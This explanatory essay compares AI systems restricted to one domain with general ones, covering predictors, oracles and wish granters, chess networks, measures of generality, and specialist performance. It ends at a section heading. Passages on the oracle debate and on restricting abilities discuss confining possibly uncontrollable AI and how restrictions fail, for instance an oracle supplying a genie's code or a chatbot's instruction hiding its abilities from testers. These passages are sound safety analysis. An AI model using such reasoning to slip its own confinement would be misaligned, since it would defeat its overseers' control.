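# AI systems restricted to one domain: expert predictors, question answerers and wish granters

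## Three kinds of system: those that predict, those that answer and those that act

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast, some answer questions and some carry out tasks. They also differ in breadth. A chatbot may answer questions about law, cookery and algebra, while a weather model only forecasts weather. A domain here is a bounded family of tasks with its own inputs, outputs and standard of success. A specialist is a system restricted to one domain, while a generalist performs well across many unrelated domains without anyone rebuilding it.

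A *predictor* takes in data and outputs probabilities for data it has not yet seen. For example, it might take weather measurements up to noon and give a 70 percent chance of rain at six. It succeeds if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that rain follows about seven in ten of its 70 percent forecasts, and if it distinguishes wet days from dry ones as well as the data allow.

A *question answerer*, which most of the literature calls an oracle, takes a question, returns an answer and does nothing else. It succeeds if the answer is true and tells the questioner what they wanted to know. This standard is harder to apply than the predictor's, because scoring a forecast only requires waiting for the outcome, while scoring an answer requires somebody who already knows the truth or has a way to check it.

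A *wish granter* takes in a goal and carries out a series of actions to achieve it, usually choosing each one based on the result of the last. It succeeds if the world ends up in the desired state, such as the parcel being at the door or the opponent's king being in checkmate.

### The oracle debate

These distinctions come from an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If such a system pursued a goal its makers had described badly, they might be unable to stop it. One recurring proposal was to build a system that only answers questions and has no means of acting. *Oracle AI*, an entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle".

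Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering a question can't be separated from the work of finding the answer. People don't notice a goal when they tell a stranger the time because glancing at a watch takes no noticeable effort. To find the right answer to a hard question, a system has to gather information and decide what to compute next, which Yudkowsky counted as pursuing a goal. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom were more hopeful. According to pedrochaves and colleagues, they reviewed ways to confine and check an oracle and cautiously concluded that it would probably be safer than an AI free to act.

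Muehlhauser (2012), in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, sorted the proposals, working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey. He first separated oracles that have goals of their own from "oracular non-AIs", which are more like very large calculators, and then divided the calculators into three:

- An *advisor* takes in data about the world and works out what its users ought to do.
- A *question answerer* takes in data together with a question and works out the answer.
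- A *predictor* takes in data and gives a probability distribution over future data.

He judged most of them either unsafe or as hard to build safely as an AI that fully shared human values. An advisor cannot say what people ought to do without a complete account of what they value, and a question answerer meets the same difficulty when somebody asks it for advice. This is a reason not to treat the advisor as a separate kind, since it is a question answerer with one fixed question. The difficulty comes from accepting any question, so a system that accepts only questions about protein shapes avoids it, because it never has to answer how people should live.

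Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described four "castes" of system, most of which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide written for a reading group on the book. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom allowed for narrow versions, and gave the pocket calculator as an example of an oracle whose domain is arithmetic.

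He also argued that the castes ultimately make the same things possible, because each can stand in for the others. A genie that receives only commands to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle can answer "what is the easiest way to get this done?" with step-by-step instructions or the source code of a genie. In his view, the castes differ in which precautions suit them. People can seal an oracle off from everything except its answers, but they can't isolate a genie nearly as well.

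"Wish granter" is a plain name for Bostrom's genie. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, gives a third name. It describes an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope, and equates it with the genie. A task-directed system can finish an order with a bounded amount of effort and resources, whereas a sovereign can always do more. The article gives several reasons why a task-directed system might be easier to make safe: it can check with its user before and during the work, it needs only as much power as the task demands, and describing one task well is simpler than describing everything people value. The article treats oracles as a subtype, since it counts answering as a task. Here it is more useful to keep the two separate, because a system that acts changes things before anybody has looked at its output.

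Real systems can be hard to classify. A reader commenting on Grace's guide suggested search engines as examples of oracles (question answerers), industrial robots and satellite navigation as genies (wish granters), and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Two of these look misplaced. Satellite navigation only tells the driver where to turn, so it is a question answerer. A self-driving car acts, but its job ends when it reaches the destination the passenger named, so it is a wish granter.

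### Training and fine-tuning

Most current systems in all three roles use neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these parameters automatically, starting from random values. A program gives the network an input for which the correct output is known, measures how far the network's output is from it, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times.

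The usual measure of a predictor's error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 if the network gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest errors, and training tends to move the parameters towards values that give probabilities matching how often outcomes occur.

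Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. Far fewer examples can be enough because the parameters start from values that already work for something. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes an early example that started with GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter network that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text from the web. Further training on chess games written as text made the network produce plausible chess moves.

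A language model such as GPT-2 begins as a predictor, because it is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers turns it into a question answerer. If a program then carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as new text, the model and program together form a wish granter. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, reports that improvements in AI increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks after the initial training.

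### Chess in all three roles

The relation between the roles is easy to see in chess, where researchers have recently used one network design for all of them. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a network that reads the board as 64 squares and outputs both a probability for every possible move and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. They trained one network with this design, Maia-3, on games between people and another, Leela-CF, on games that a strong chess program, Leela Chess Zero, had played against itself.

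Maia-3 is a predictor. It takes the current chess position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, and its main output is a probability for each move the human might make. It was trained on fast games from the website Lichess, resampled so that weak and strong players counted equally. On a test set of 884,049 positions, its top-ranked move matched the person's move 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the best earlier system. No predictor can score perfectly because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

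Predicting a player's moves and beating that player are different skills. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) distinguish two questions, "What move will a human play?" and "What move should be played?" They tested whether a program built to answer the second could answer the first if it was weakened. They used 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program, each looking ahead to a different depth. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Such programs match human moves only when good play and human play happen to coincide.

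Changing the training data did work. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the network design of a wish granter, a program that plays to win, and turned it into a predictor by training it on human games instead of games against itself and removing the part that searches ahead. They made nine such networks, one for each band of skill, and each predicted best for players near its own band.

The question "who stands better?" calls for the network's other output. In chess a win counts one point and a draw half a point, so the expected score for a player is

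*E* = P(win) + ½ P(draw),

and a player with *E* above one half stands better. Here the line between predicting and answering becomes thin, since the answer is a forecast of the result. Which forecast it is depends on the training games. Maia-3 estimates how a game between two people with these ratings would end, and Leela-CF how a game between strong programs would. An endgame that one side can win only with twenty exact moves might come out as nearly certain in the second sense and nearly even, for two beginners, in the first. Anyone who uses the output as an answer has to know which of the two questions it answers.

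Chess researchers routinely use playing programs as question answerers too. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes using Stockfish 17 "as an oracle" in training another network.

To get a system that plays to win, one adds a short loop around the network. The program lists the legal moves in the position *s*, tries each on a copy of the board, reads off the expected score *E*(*s*, *m*) that the player would have after move *m*, and plays

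*m*\* = argmax *E*(*s*, *m*),

the move with the highest value. It waits for the reply and starts again. The network itself stays exactly as it was, with no further training. Monroe and colleagues tested Leela-CF both ways. When it simply played the move its first output ranked highest, it reached a rating of 2374 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64 percent against the weaker side. When it tried every legal move and took the best value, it reached 2466, for about twenty times the computation.

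An earlier experiment showed the same thing with networks trained only to estimate numbers. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 rate about 15 billion moves from ten million chess games and trained networks to reproduce the ratings. The largest networks reached grandmaster level against people on Lichess by always playing the move they rated highest, without looking further ahead.

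Maia-3 needs just as little to become a player. It can simply play its most probable move each turn, though it will then imitate human play, including typical errors. Since it also has a win, draw and loss output, the same loop would make it choose moves for their value. It would presumably play less well than Leela-CF because it was trained on amateurs' games. Its predictions can also be passed to a stronger program. *Matilda* (2026) starts from Maia-3's move probabilities and uses human-like move choice to guide a chess engine's search.

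So whether a system predicts, answers or acts depends on the network and the surrounding program together, and someone with a good predictor may need only a few lines of code to turn it into a wish granter. This step is unusually easy in chess because the rules specify every available action and the exact position that follows from it. To turn a network that predicts how patients fare into a system that treats them, its builders would have to supply the possible treatments, a reliable estimate of what each one would do, and some way to administer them.

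The table gives one system from 2025 or 2026 for each role. The general systems are language models at successive stages: after initial training, after fine-tuning to answer questions, and after being connected to a computer they can operate.

| Role | General | Specialist (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Llama 4 Maverick, base version (Meta, 2025): the next piece of a text | Maia-3 (2026): a person's next move |
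| Question answerer | GPT-5 without tools (OpenAI, 2025): questions on most subjects | Stockfish 17 (version of May 2025), when used to judge a position |
| Wish granter | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025): errands on the web and in documents | Leela Chess Zero with a Chessformer network (2026): winning games |

The systems in the right-hand column seem safer than their neighbours, and much recent thinking about AI safety relies on that impression. It is unclear whether restricting a system to one domain makes it easier to assess, so that people can find out what it can do and how often it fails. It is also unclear whether the restriction makes the system easier to control, so that its operators can direct, limit, correct and stop it. The answers may differ across the three roles, because people can still choose not to use a bad forecast or answer, while a bad action has already happened.

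## What it means to be restricted to one domain

People would call both a weather model and a bank's chatbot specialised, but they may be narrow for different reasons. The weather model can take in nothing but weather measurements. The chatbot may be narrow only because the bank has told it to talk about banking, and it may still be able to write a poem or explain how to pick a lock.

### Five places for a restriction

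A restriction can sit in any of five places:

- *Inputs and outputs.* The system can receive only some kinds of data and produce only some kinds of result. Maia-3, the chess predictor, takes in positions and ratings and gives out moves and results.
- *Training data.* The examples it learned from all come from one field.
- *Training objective.* Training improved its score at one task, such as winning at Go.
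- *Abilities.* The finished system does well at tasks in one domain and badly at others.
- *Permitted uses.* The operator lets people use it for some purposes and forbids the rest, by instructions to the system or by terms of service.

Developers can try to keep a system's abilities narrow by limiting its inputs and outputs, its data or its objective, with varying success. A rule about permitted uses doesn't change what the system is able to do.

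Systems are often narrow in some of these five respects and broad in others. When researchers trained GPT-2 further on chess games, the new data were narrow, but the objective was still to predict text, and the network could still read and write any text. Toxicity detectors, which flag abusive comments on websites, output only a rating, and *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) lists them as narrow systems. But the comments can be about anything, and a detector that can tell an insult from a joke has probably learned a good deal about politics, football and slang.

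Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that builders can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge of the world. His example is machine translation. Translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text, and wide knowledge can improve their translations, but their only task is to translate.

The table sets out four systems, on the assumption that only the chatbot's operator has made rules about use.

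| System | Inputs and outputs | Training data | Objective | Abilities | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Chess | Chess | Chess | Chess | Any |
| GPT-2 after training on chess | Any text | Web text, then chess | Predict text | Chess, perhaps some English | Any |
| Toxicity detector | Any comment in, a rating out | Comments on many subjects | Match people's ratings | Rating comments | Any |
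| Chatbot told to discuss only medicine | Any text | Most subjects | Predict text, then answer well | Most subjects | Medicine |

### The redesign test

One simple test of narrowness is whether a system can move to another domain without a redesign. In a 2013 version of this test, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, counts as domain-specific because nobody can set it to sort mail. A person, by contrast, can work as a cook, then a driver, then a babysitter, perhaps after some teaching.

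*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws a similar contrast within chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow systems in much the same way. When the context or the required behaviour changes slightly, a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure them.

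The test works well for Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand. It works less well for neural networks, because engineers can often keep a network's design and retrain it on different data, and it is unclear whether that counts as a redesign. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts a system as general only if it solves problems in different fields without retraining in each. Read strictly, that condition would also exclude people, since a cook needs lessons to learn to drive.

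The boundary between domains is also unclear. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test AI agents, reports that systems trained on spatial tasks at one scale fail at another. A system that has learned surgical stitching, which happens within centimetres, won't be able to plan a city. Spatial reasoning could therefore be one domain or several, depending on who defines the domains.

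Finally, the test gives a yes or a no, and doesn't show how well the system does in each domain. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that.

### Measuring breadth

Suppose two systems take ten tests: chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), Go, translation, tax law, medical diagnosis, route planning, algebra, weather forecasting and essay writing. Each test's questions are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10.

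- The *even* system solves every question up to difficulty 3 in all ten tests and nothing harder. It scores 0.3 on each test.
- The *concentrated* system solves every question in chess, shogi and Go and none in the other seven. It scores 1 on three tests and 0 on the rest.

Both systems average 0.3 across the ten fields. The redesign test favours the even system because it already works in all ten, though poorly.

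**Universal intelligence.** Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to a system's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, with a reward for winning. Their measure is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the system, *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate with rewards totalling at most 1, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the system's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. No program can compute *K* in general, and Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

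Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns high rewards only in chess, and chess has little weight. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits longer than the one for a game of guessing coin tosses, chess has 2^(−1000) of the coin game's weight, or about 10^(−301). Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best action.

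For the two systems in the example, everything depends on the weights. If all ten tests weigh the same, the systems tie. If each board game takes one bit less to describe than each of the other tests, it counts double, and the totals are

even: 0.3 × (3 × 2 + 7 × 1) = 3.9
concentrated: 1 × (3 × 2) = 6.

If each game takes one more bit, the other tests count double and the order reverses, with the even system winning by 5.1 to 3.

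Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that the sum still works as a measure when *E* contains only one domain of interest instead of every environment. They propose games as the domain, and replace *K* with a computable measure, the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run. Testers could then draw games at random, picking simple ones more often, and average the results.

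Summing over a single domain *D* gives a measure of strength in that domain. On the three board games alone, the concentrated system beats the even one by 1 to 0.3, whatever the weights. But this sum contains no information about anything else the system can do. The full measure is the total of two parts:

Υ(*π*) = (sum over environments in *D*) + (sum over environments outside *D*).

The second part is out-of-domain ability. A perfect specialist would have near-maximum ability inside its domain and no more ability outside it than a system acting at random. People who argue that a system is safe because it is narrow are relying on its out-of-domain ability being small, which a test confined to the domain can't show.

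*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates a system's generality from its capability, which a total score mixes together. Under its definition, a system is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low. A household assistant that can do all simple tasks but nothing harder is general without being very capable.

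Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves. Plotted against *h*, this gives a curve that normally falls as tasks get harder. Capability is the area under it:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

Generality depends on how far the curve resembles a single step, with everything solved on the left and nothing on the right. To measure this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take *M* = ∫ *h* · *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, which grows when successes lie at high difficulties, and define

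spread *S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²), and generality = 1/*S*.

The even system's curve stays at 1 up to difficulty 3 and then drops to 0, so *Ψ* = 3, *M* = 4.5 and *S* = √(9 − 9) = 0, which makes its generality infinite. The concentrated system solves three questions in ten at every difficulty, so its curve is flat at 0.3. Its *Ψ* is also 3, but *M* = 15 and *S* = √(30 − 9) ≈ 4.6, which gives a generality of about 0.22. The two systems are equally capable, but only the even system's success depends on difficulty. A system that solved only the questions above difficulty 7 would be even less general. It would also have *Ψ* = 3, but its spread would be about 6.5 and its generality about 0.15.

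An even set of scores doesn't guarantee this result. If the even system had solved a random three in ten questions at every difficulty in every test, it would still score 0.3 throughout, but its curve would be flat and its generality would be 0.22, the same as the concentrated system's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which the agent that looks less general is the more general one. Two agents each average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But the second reliably solves the easy items and fails the hard ones, whereas the first fails some items at every level of difficulty because it gets everything in one subject area wrong.

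They also applied the measure to real results, including a test of continuing letter series taken by 48 people and 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored well overall and solved some difficult series. But they failed on easy series with a different kind of pattern, and scored as less general than most of the people.

The weak point is the difficulty scale. The difficulty of a letter series can be calculated from the length and running time of a program that produces it, but there is no agreed way to decide whether a hard chess problem is as hard as a hard tax question. If testers use the share of people who fail a task, they reintroduce a human standard.

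**Levels.** Other researchers sort systems into grades. Morris and colleagues use a grid with two columns, narrow and general. The rows compare performance with that of people:

- Level 1, *emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, *competent*: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Level 3, *expert*: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 4, *exceptional* (originally *virtuoso*): at least the 99th percentile
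- Level 5, *superhuman*: better than everybody

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. If an unskilled person would score roughly 0.3 and a score of 1 is better than any person's, the even system is an emerging general system and the concentrated one is a superhuman narrow system. The grid doesn't rank either above the other overall, which seems right because they are good for different things.

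*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the grid's step from percentiles to levels needs further specification. The grid also has only two columns. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third, "broad", for complex tasks across several domains.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide breadth more finely. They treat it as one of four properties that matter for governing AI agents, along with autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of goals. Their scale runs as follows:

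| Grade | What the agent can do | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call for different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | Most human cognitive domains | |
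| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

The concentrated system is clearly G.2. The even system could be G.4 or G.0, depending on whether a score of 0.3 counts as operating successfully. The scale doesn't set a threshold for success, so a grade of breadth means little until someone chooses one.

### The capacity to learn and the competence already learned

The worked comparisons so far concern what a system can do at the moment of testing. Chollet thinks this is the wrong thing to measure if the subject is intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. A system's intelligence lies in how efficiently it acquires new skills. For a chosen range of tasks, he defines it as the average over those tasks of

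*ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

*θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value people place on reaching that level. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the system there, each with its probability *p*(*C*). *GD* is generalisation difficulty, or how much the solution differs from the simplest one that handles the training examples. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *E* is the relevant new information it received.

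Suppose two learners reach the same standard at Go, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. One needed knowledge and experience totalling 0.5, so its score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The other needed 1.6, so its score is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The first is over three times as intelligent in Chollet's sense, although they play equally well.

Test scores alone therefore can't rank the even system against the concentrated one, though they can rule out some cases. If solving a test means scoring 0.5, and the learner that produced the even system can never score above 0.3, that learner gets no credit, while the other gets credit for three games. If the threshold is 0.25, both get credit, and their ranking depends on how each learner reached its scores.

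Drexler separates learning from competence for a different reason, which is his interest in control. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly and an expert intelligent because the expert performs well. Learning and competence go together in humans, but they don't have to. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, colleagues would still recognise the expertise. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that stays fixed. A game-playing program, for example, learns from rewards during training and plays without them afterwards.

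In Drexler's view, a highly competent system need not keep changing. Its operators can test a fixed version and expect copies of it to behave the same way. Learning can stay in a separate development process with its own safeguards. This helps anyone who wants specialist systems, because a broad development process can still produce a narrow product.

Language models make it harder to separate present competence from the ability to learn. A model with fixed parameters can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the text it receives, so freezing the parameters stops only one kind of learning. Morris and colleagues mention this ability among the reasons some researchers already call such models general. A test of a language model's present competence should include tasks that it has to learn during the test. Schaul and colleagues allowed for this by dividing their proposed test into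 an unscored learning phase and an evaluation phase, and the system chooses when to move from one to the other.

### People as specialists

Several of these scales treat people as the standard of generality, which is open to doubt. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain processes signals from the senses and is "quite specialised". They leave open how well a person would score on their measure.

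Chollet compares the mind with the body. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved for, such as swimming, climbing Everest and playing basketball, but they are useless in most of the universe. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, which resembles finding one's way on the ground, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They solve puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and not at all in four. Chollet argues that general intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that humans choose which range matters.

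*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. It argues that people think Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only because they compare him with other people, and that ordinary software plays much better than he does.

They also report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk say this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

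The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hassabis and Musk describe a capacity to learn under ideal conditions, while Carlsen's chess is an example of competence reached in one lifetime. Even if the question is only what people can learn in practice, whether they count as general depends on the list of tasks. People are specialists when the list includes all computable problems, but they were the most general learners known until recently when it includes only the jobs people pay each other to do. That is to be expected, since people made the second list.

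Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale of general intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments, and different reasonable ways of weighting them give very different scores. The one-bit change in the example above had this effect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still consider chess machines and self-driving cars narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. The more similar two systems are, the more their ranking tends to depend on which goals and environments are counted. It is safe to call Maia-3 narrower than a chatbot, but much less safe to say which of two chatbots is more general.

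### Four hard cases

In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* calls it narrow because it became skilled through millions of games of self-play, not by applying what it knew from one game to another. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable".

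They disagree partly because "AlphaZero" refers to both a learning method and the set of players it produced. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the chess player can't play shogi. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, each player would be G.1, while the method, which masters a family of board games, fits G.2. In Chollet's framework, the training procedure is an "intelligent system" and the finished player is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence in his sense.

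The chess player is domain-specific by the redesign test. The result for the method is less definite, since it needs the rules of each new game and a fresh round of training, but no new way of learning. Somebody who has the method and enough computing power can make other specialists, which somebody who has only the chess player can't do.

A chatbot told to discuss only medicine is restricted in its permitted uses. Morris and colleagues hold that a system's classification should depend on what it could do, whether or not anybody deploys it that way. By that principle, the chatbot is still a general system.

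A careless test could miss this. On the ten tests above, an obedient chatbot might answer the diagnosis questions and refuse the other nine sets. Its scores would look like a specialist's, and its generality in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense would be low. If the testers removed the instruction and ran the tests again, the same parameters would produce a generalist's scores. The first result fairly describes what a cooperative patient will encounter, but anyone assessing what could go wrong needs the second.

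The operator could add a separate program that blocks any input or output not about medicine. The restriction would then depend on how well that program recognised medical text, and no longer on the chatbot following its instructions. The chatbot would still have its abilities in other domains.

**A language model fine-tuned on law** is still a generalist, though especially good at one subject, unless the training damaged its other abilities. Fine-tuning usually aims to add legal skill, which doesn't require removing other skills. In Morris and colleagues' grid, a general system can reach a higher level on a narrow subset of tasks.

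Training a new network only on legal texts would restrict the data much more firmly, but the network's abilities might still be broader than the label "law" suggests. The label describes where the texts came from and is only a rough guide to their content. Courts rule on surgical errors, collapsed bridges and chemical patents, and their judgments explain the facts. A network that learned to predict such judgments well would also learn some medicine, engineering and chemistry.

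A mathematics system might take in a statement and return a proof, which a separate program can check. Proving mathematical statements is a domain by any ordinary definition. The system can't chat, drive or diagnose illness, and it would probably count as G.2.

But people in other fields often turn their problems into mathematics. Engineers do it to find out whether a bridge will stand, and codebreakers do it to find out whether a cipher is secure. As long as a person does the translating, the system's abilities remain narrow, though its answers can matter almost anywhere. If a language model does the translating, the model and the prover together make a much broader system than the prover alone, just as a chess network and a short search program together make a player. A chess system is much less useful outside its domain, because hardly any practical problems can be turned into chess positions.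 Two systems can therefore have equally narrow abilities but differ greatly in how widely their answers are useful, and none of the measures above would show this difference if applied to each system on its own.

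## Whether specialists perform as well as generalists

Anyone who restricts an AI system to one domain to make it safer will want to know whether the restriction reduces its performance. A hospital loses nothing by using a specialist that does its job as well as a generalist, but its doctors will have a reason to go back to the general system if the specialist does worse.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, expect specialists to outperform generalists. They think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to fold proteins better than a system built only for that.

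### The argument from limited resources

Every system has limited energy, computing time and memory. Dividing these among more tasks leaves less for each, and with infinitely many tasks each share falls to zero. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same trade-off in evolution, where an organism that can live in many habitats never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them.

Training a neural network on several tasks adjusts the same parameters for all of them, so a change that reduces the error on one task may increase it on another. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance *negative transfer*. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026), a comparison of 61 language models on medical tests, includes a possible example. A version of Qwen3 that handles both images and text did worse on medical text than a text-only version of the same size. But this is only one pair, and the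 two versions may also differ in other details of their training.

Some large language models reduce the conflict by sending each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues think this shows that even apparently general models perform best by specialising internally. They may be right, but this doesn't help anyone who wants a narrow system, because the model as a whole is still general.

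Finding a good plan can take an impossibly long time in the worst case. An agent that only has to handle one kind of environment can use that environment's regularities to avoid such cases. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves one warehouse can rely on the aisles staying where they are.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues give their argument a mathematical basis with the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no general-purpose method works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in 1997 as a result about search. A search method looks for an input with a high value, trying one input at a time and using the values found so far to choose the next. Let *f* be the function that gives the values, *m* the number of tries and *d* the list of values found. For any two methods *a* and *b* that never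 try the same input twice,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f* from one finite set to another. Averaged over all those functions, a clever method finds high values no more often than one that picks inputs at random. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for methods that learn from examples.

Suppose someone records whether each of three days was wet or dry. There are eight possible records. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts a change. Each is right in four of the eight records, and no other rule can do better. But real weather tends to persist. If seven days in ten are like the day before, the first forecaster is right 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent.

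The two forecasters tie only when all eight records count equally. The theorem also assumes that all functions count equally, and nearly all functions have no pattern to learn. A function that outputs yes or no for each of 1,024 inputs takes 1,024 bits to write out. Fewer than one in a thousand such functions has a description more than ten bits shorter. The tasks people want done, such as reading scans or translating letters, are among the very few with a lot of pattern.

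A method could therefore do better than its rivals on every task people care about, as long as it did worse on patternless ones. A generalist that beat every specialist at the specialist's own job wouldn't contradict the theorem.

The theorem does support a weaker claim that Goldfeder and colleagues also make, that a method does well only when its assumptions fit its problems. For example, the chess networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained on human games predicted human moves better than a much stronger chess program did. But the theorem can't show whether assumptions that suit medicine also suit law, which depends on how much the two fields have in common.

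### The argument from transfer and scale

The opposing argument is that real tasks have a lot in common. Working out a company's tax requires following long sentences, applying a rule with exceptions and doing arithmetic, and a network can learn all of these skills from texts that never mention tax. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

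The budgets also differ. A general model has far more potential customers than a tax model, so its developer can afford to spend far more on training it. A simple model shows how these two advantages combine. Suppose a developer divides a training budget *B* equally among *n* domains, and a fraction *s* of what the network learns in each domain is useful in all the others. The spending that helps any one domain is then

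*B* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

A specialist's developer spends a smaller budget *b* on that domain alone. The generalist comes out ahead if

*B*/*b* > 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If 100 domains have nothing in common, a generalist needs 100 times a specialist's budget to match the specialist in its domain. If a fifth of the learning in each domain carries over to the others, the generalist needs about five times the specialist's budget, and if half does, about twice. Negative transfer would raise these figures, but they would be lower if the specialist's developer ran out of medical or legal texts before running out of money.

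In this model, the specialist always outperforms the generalist when they have equal budgets and enough material. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right for a fixed budget, but actual budgets are far from equal.

They accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. These two claims are consistent, but they don't answer the point about budgets.

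The size of *s* has to be measured by experiment. Some experiments compare a specialist product with the best general models, which is useful to a hospital choosing between them. Others compare one model before and after training in a domain, which isolates the effect of that training. A network built from scratch for something like weather data is a separate case, because it may share nothing with a language model.

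### Clinical products against general models

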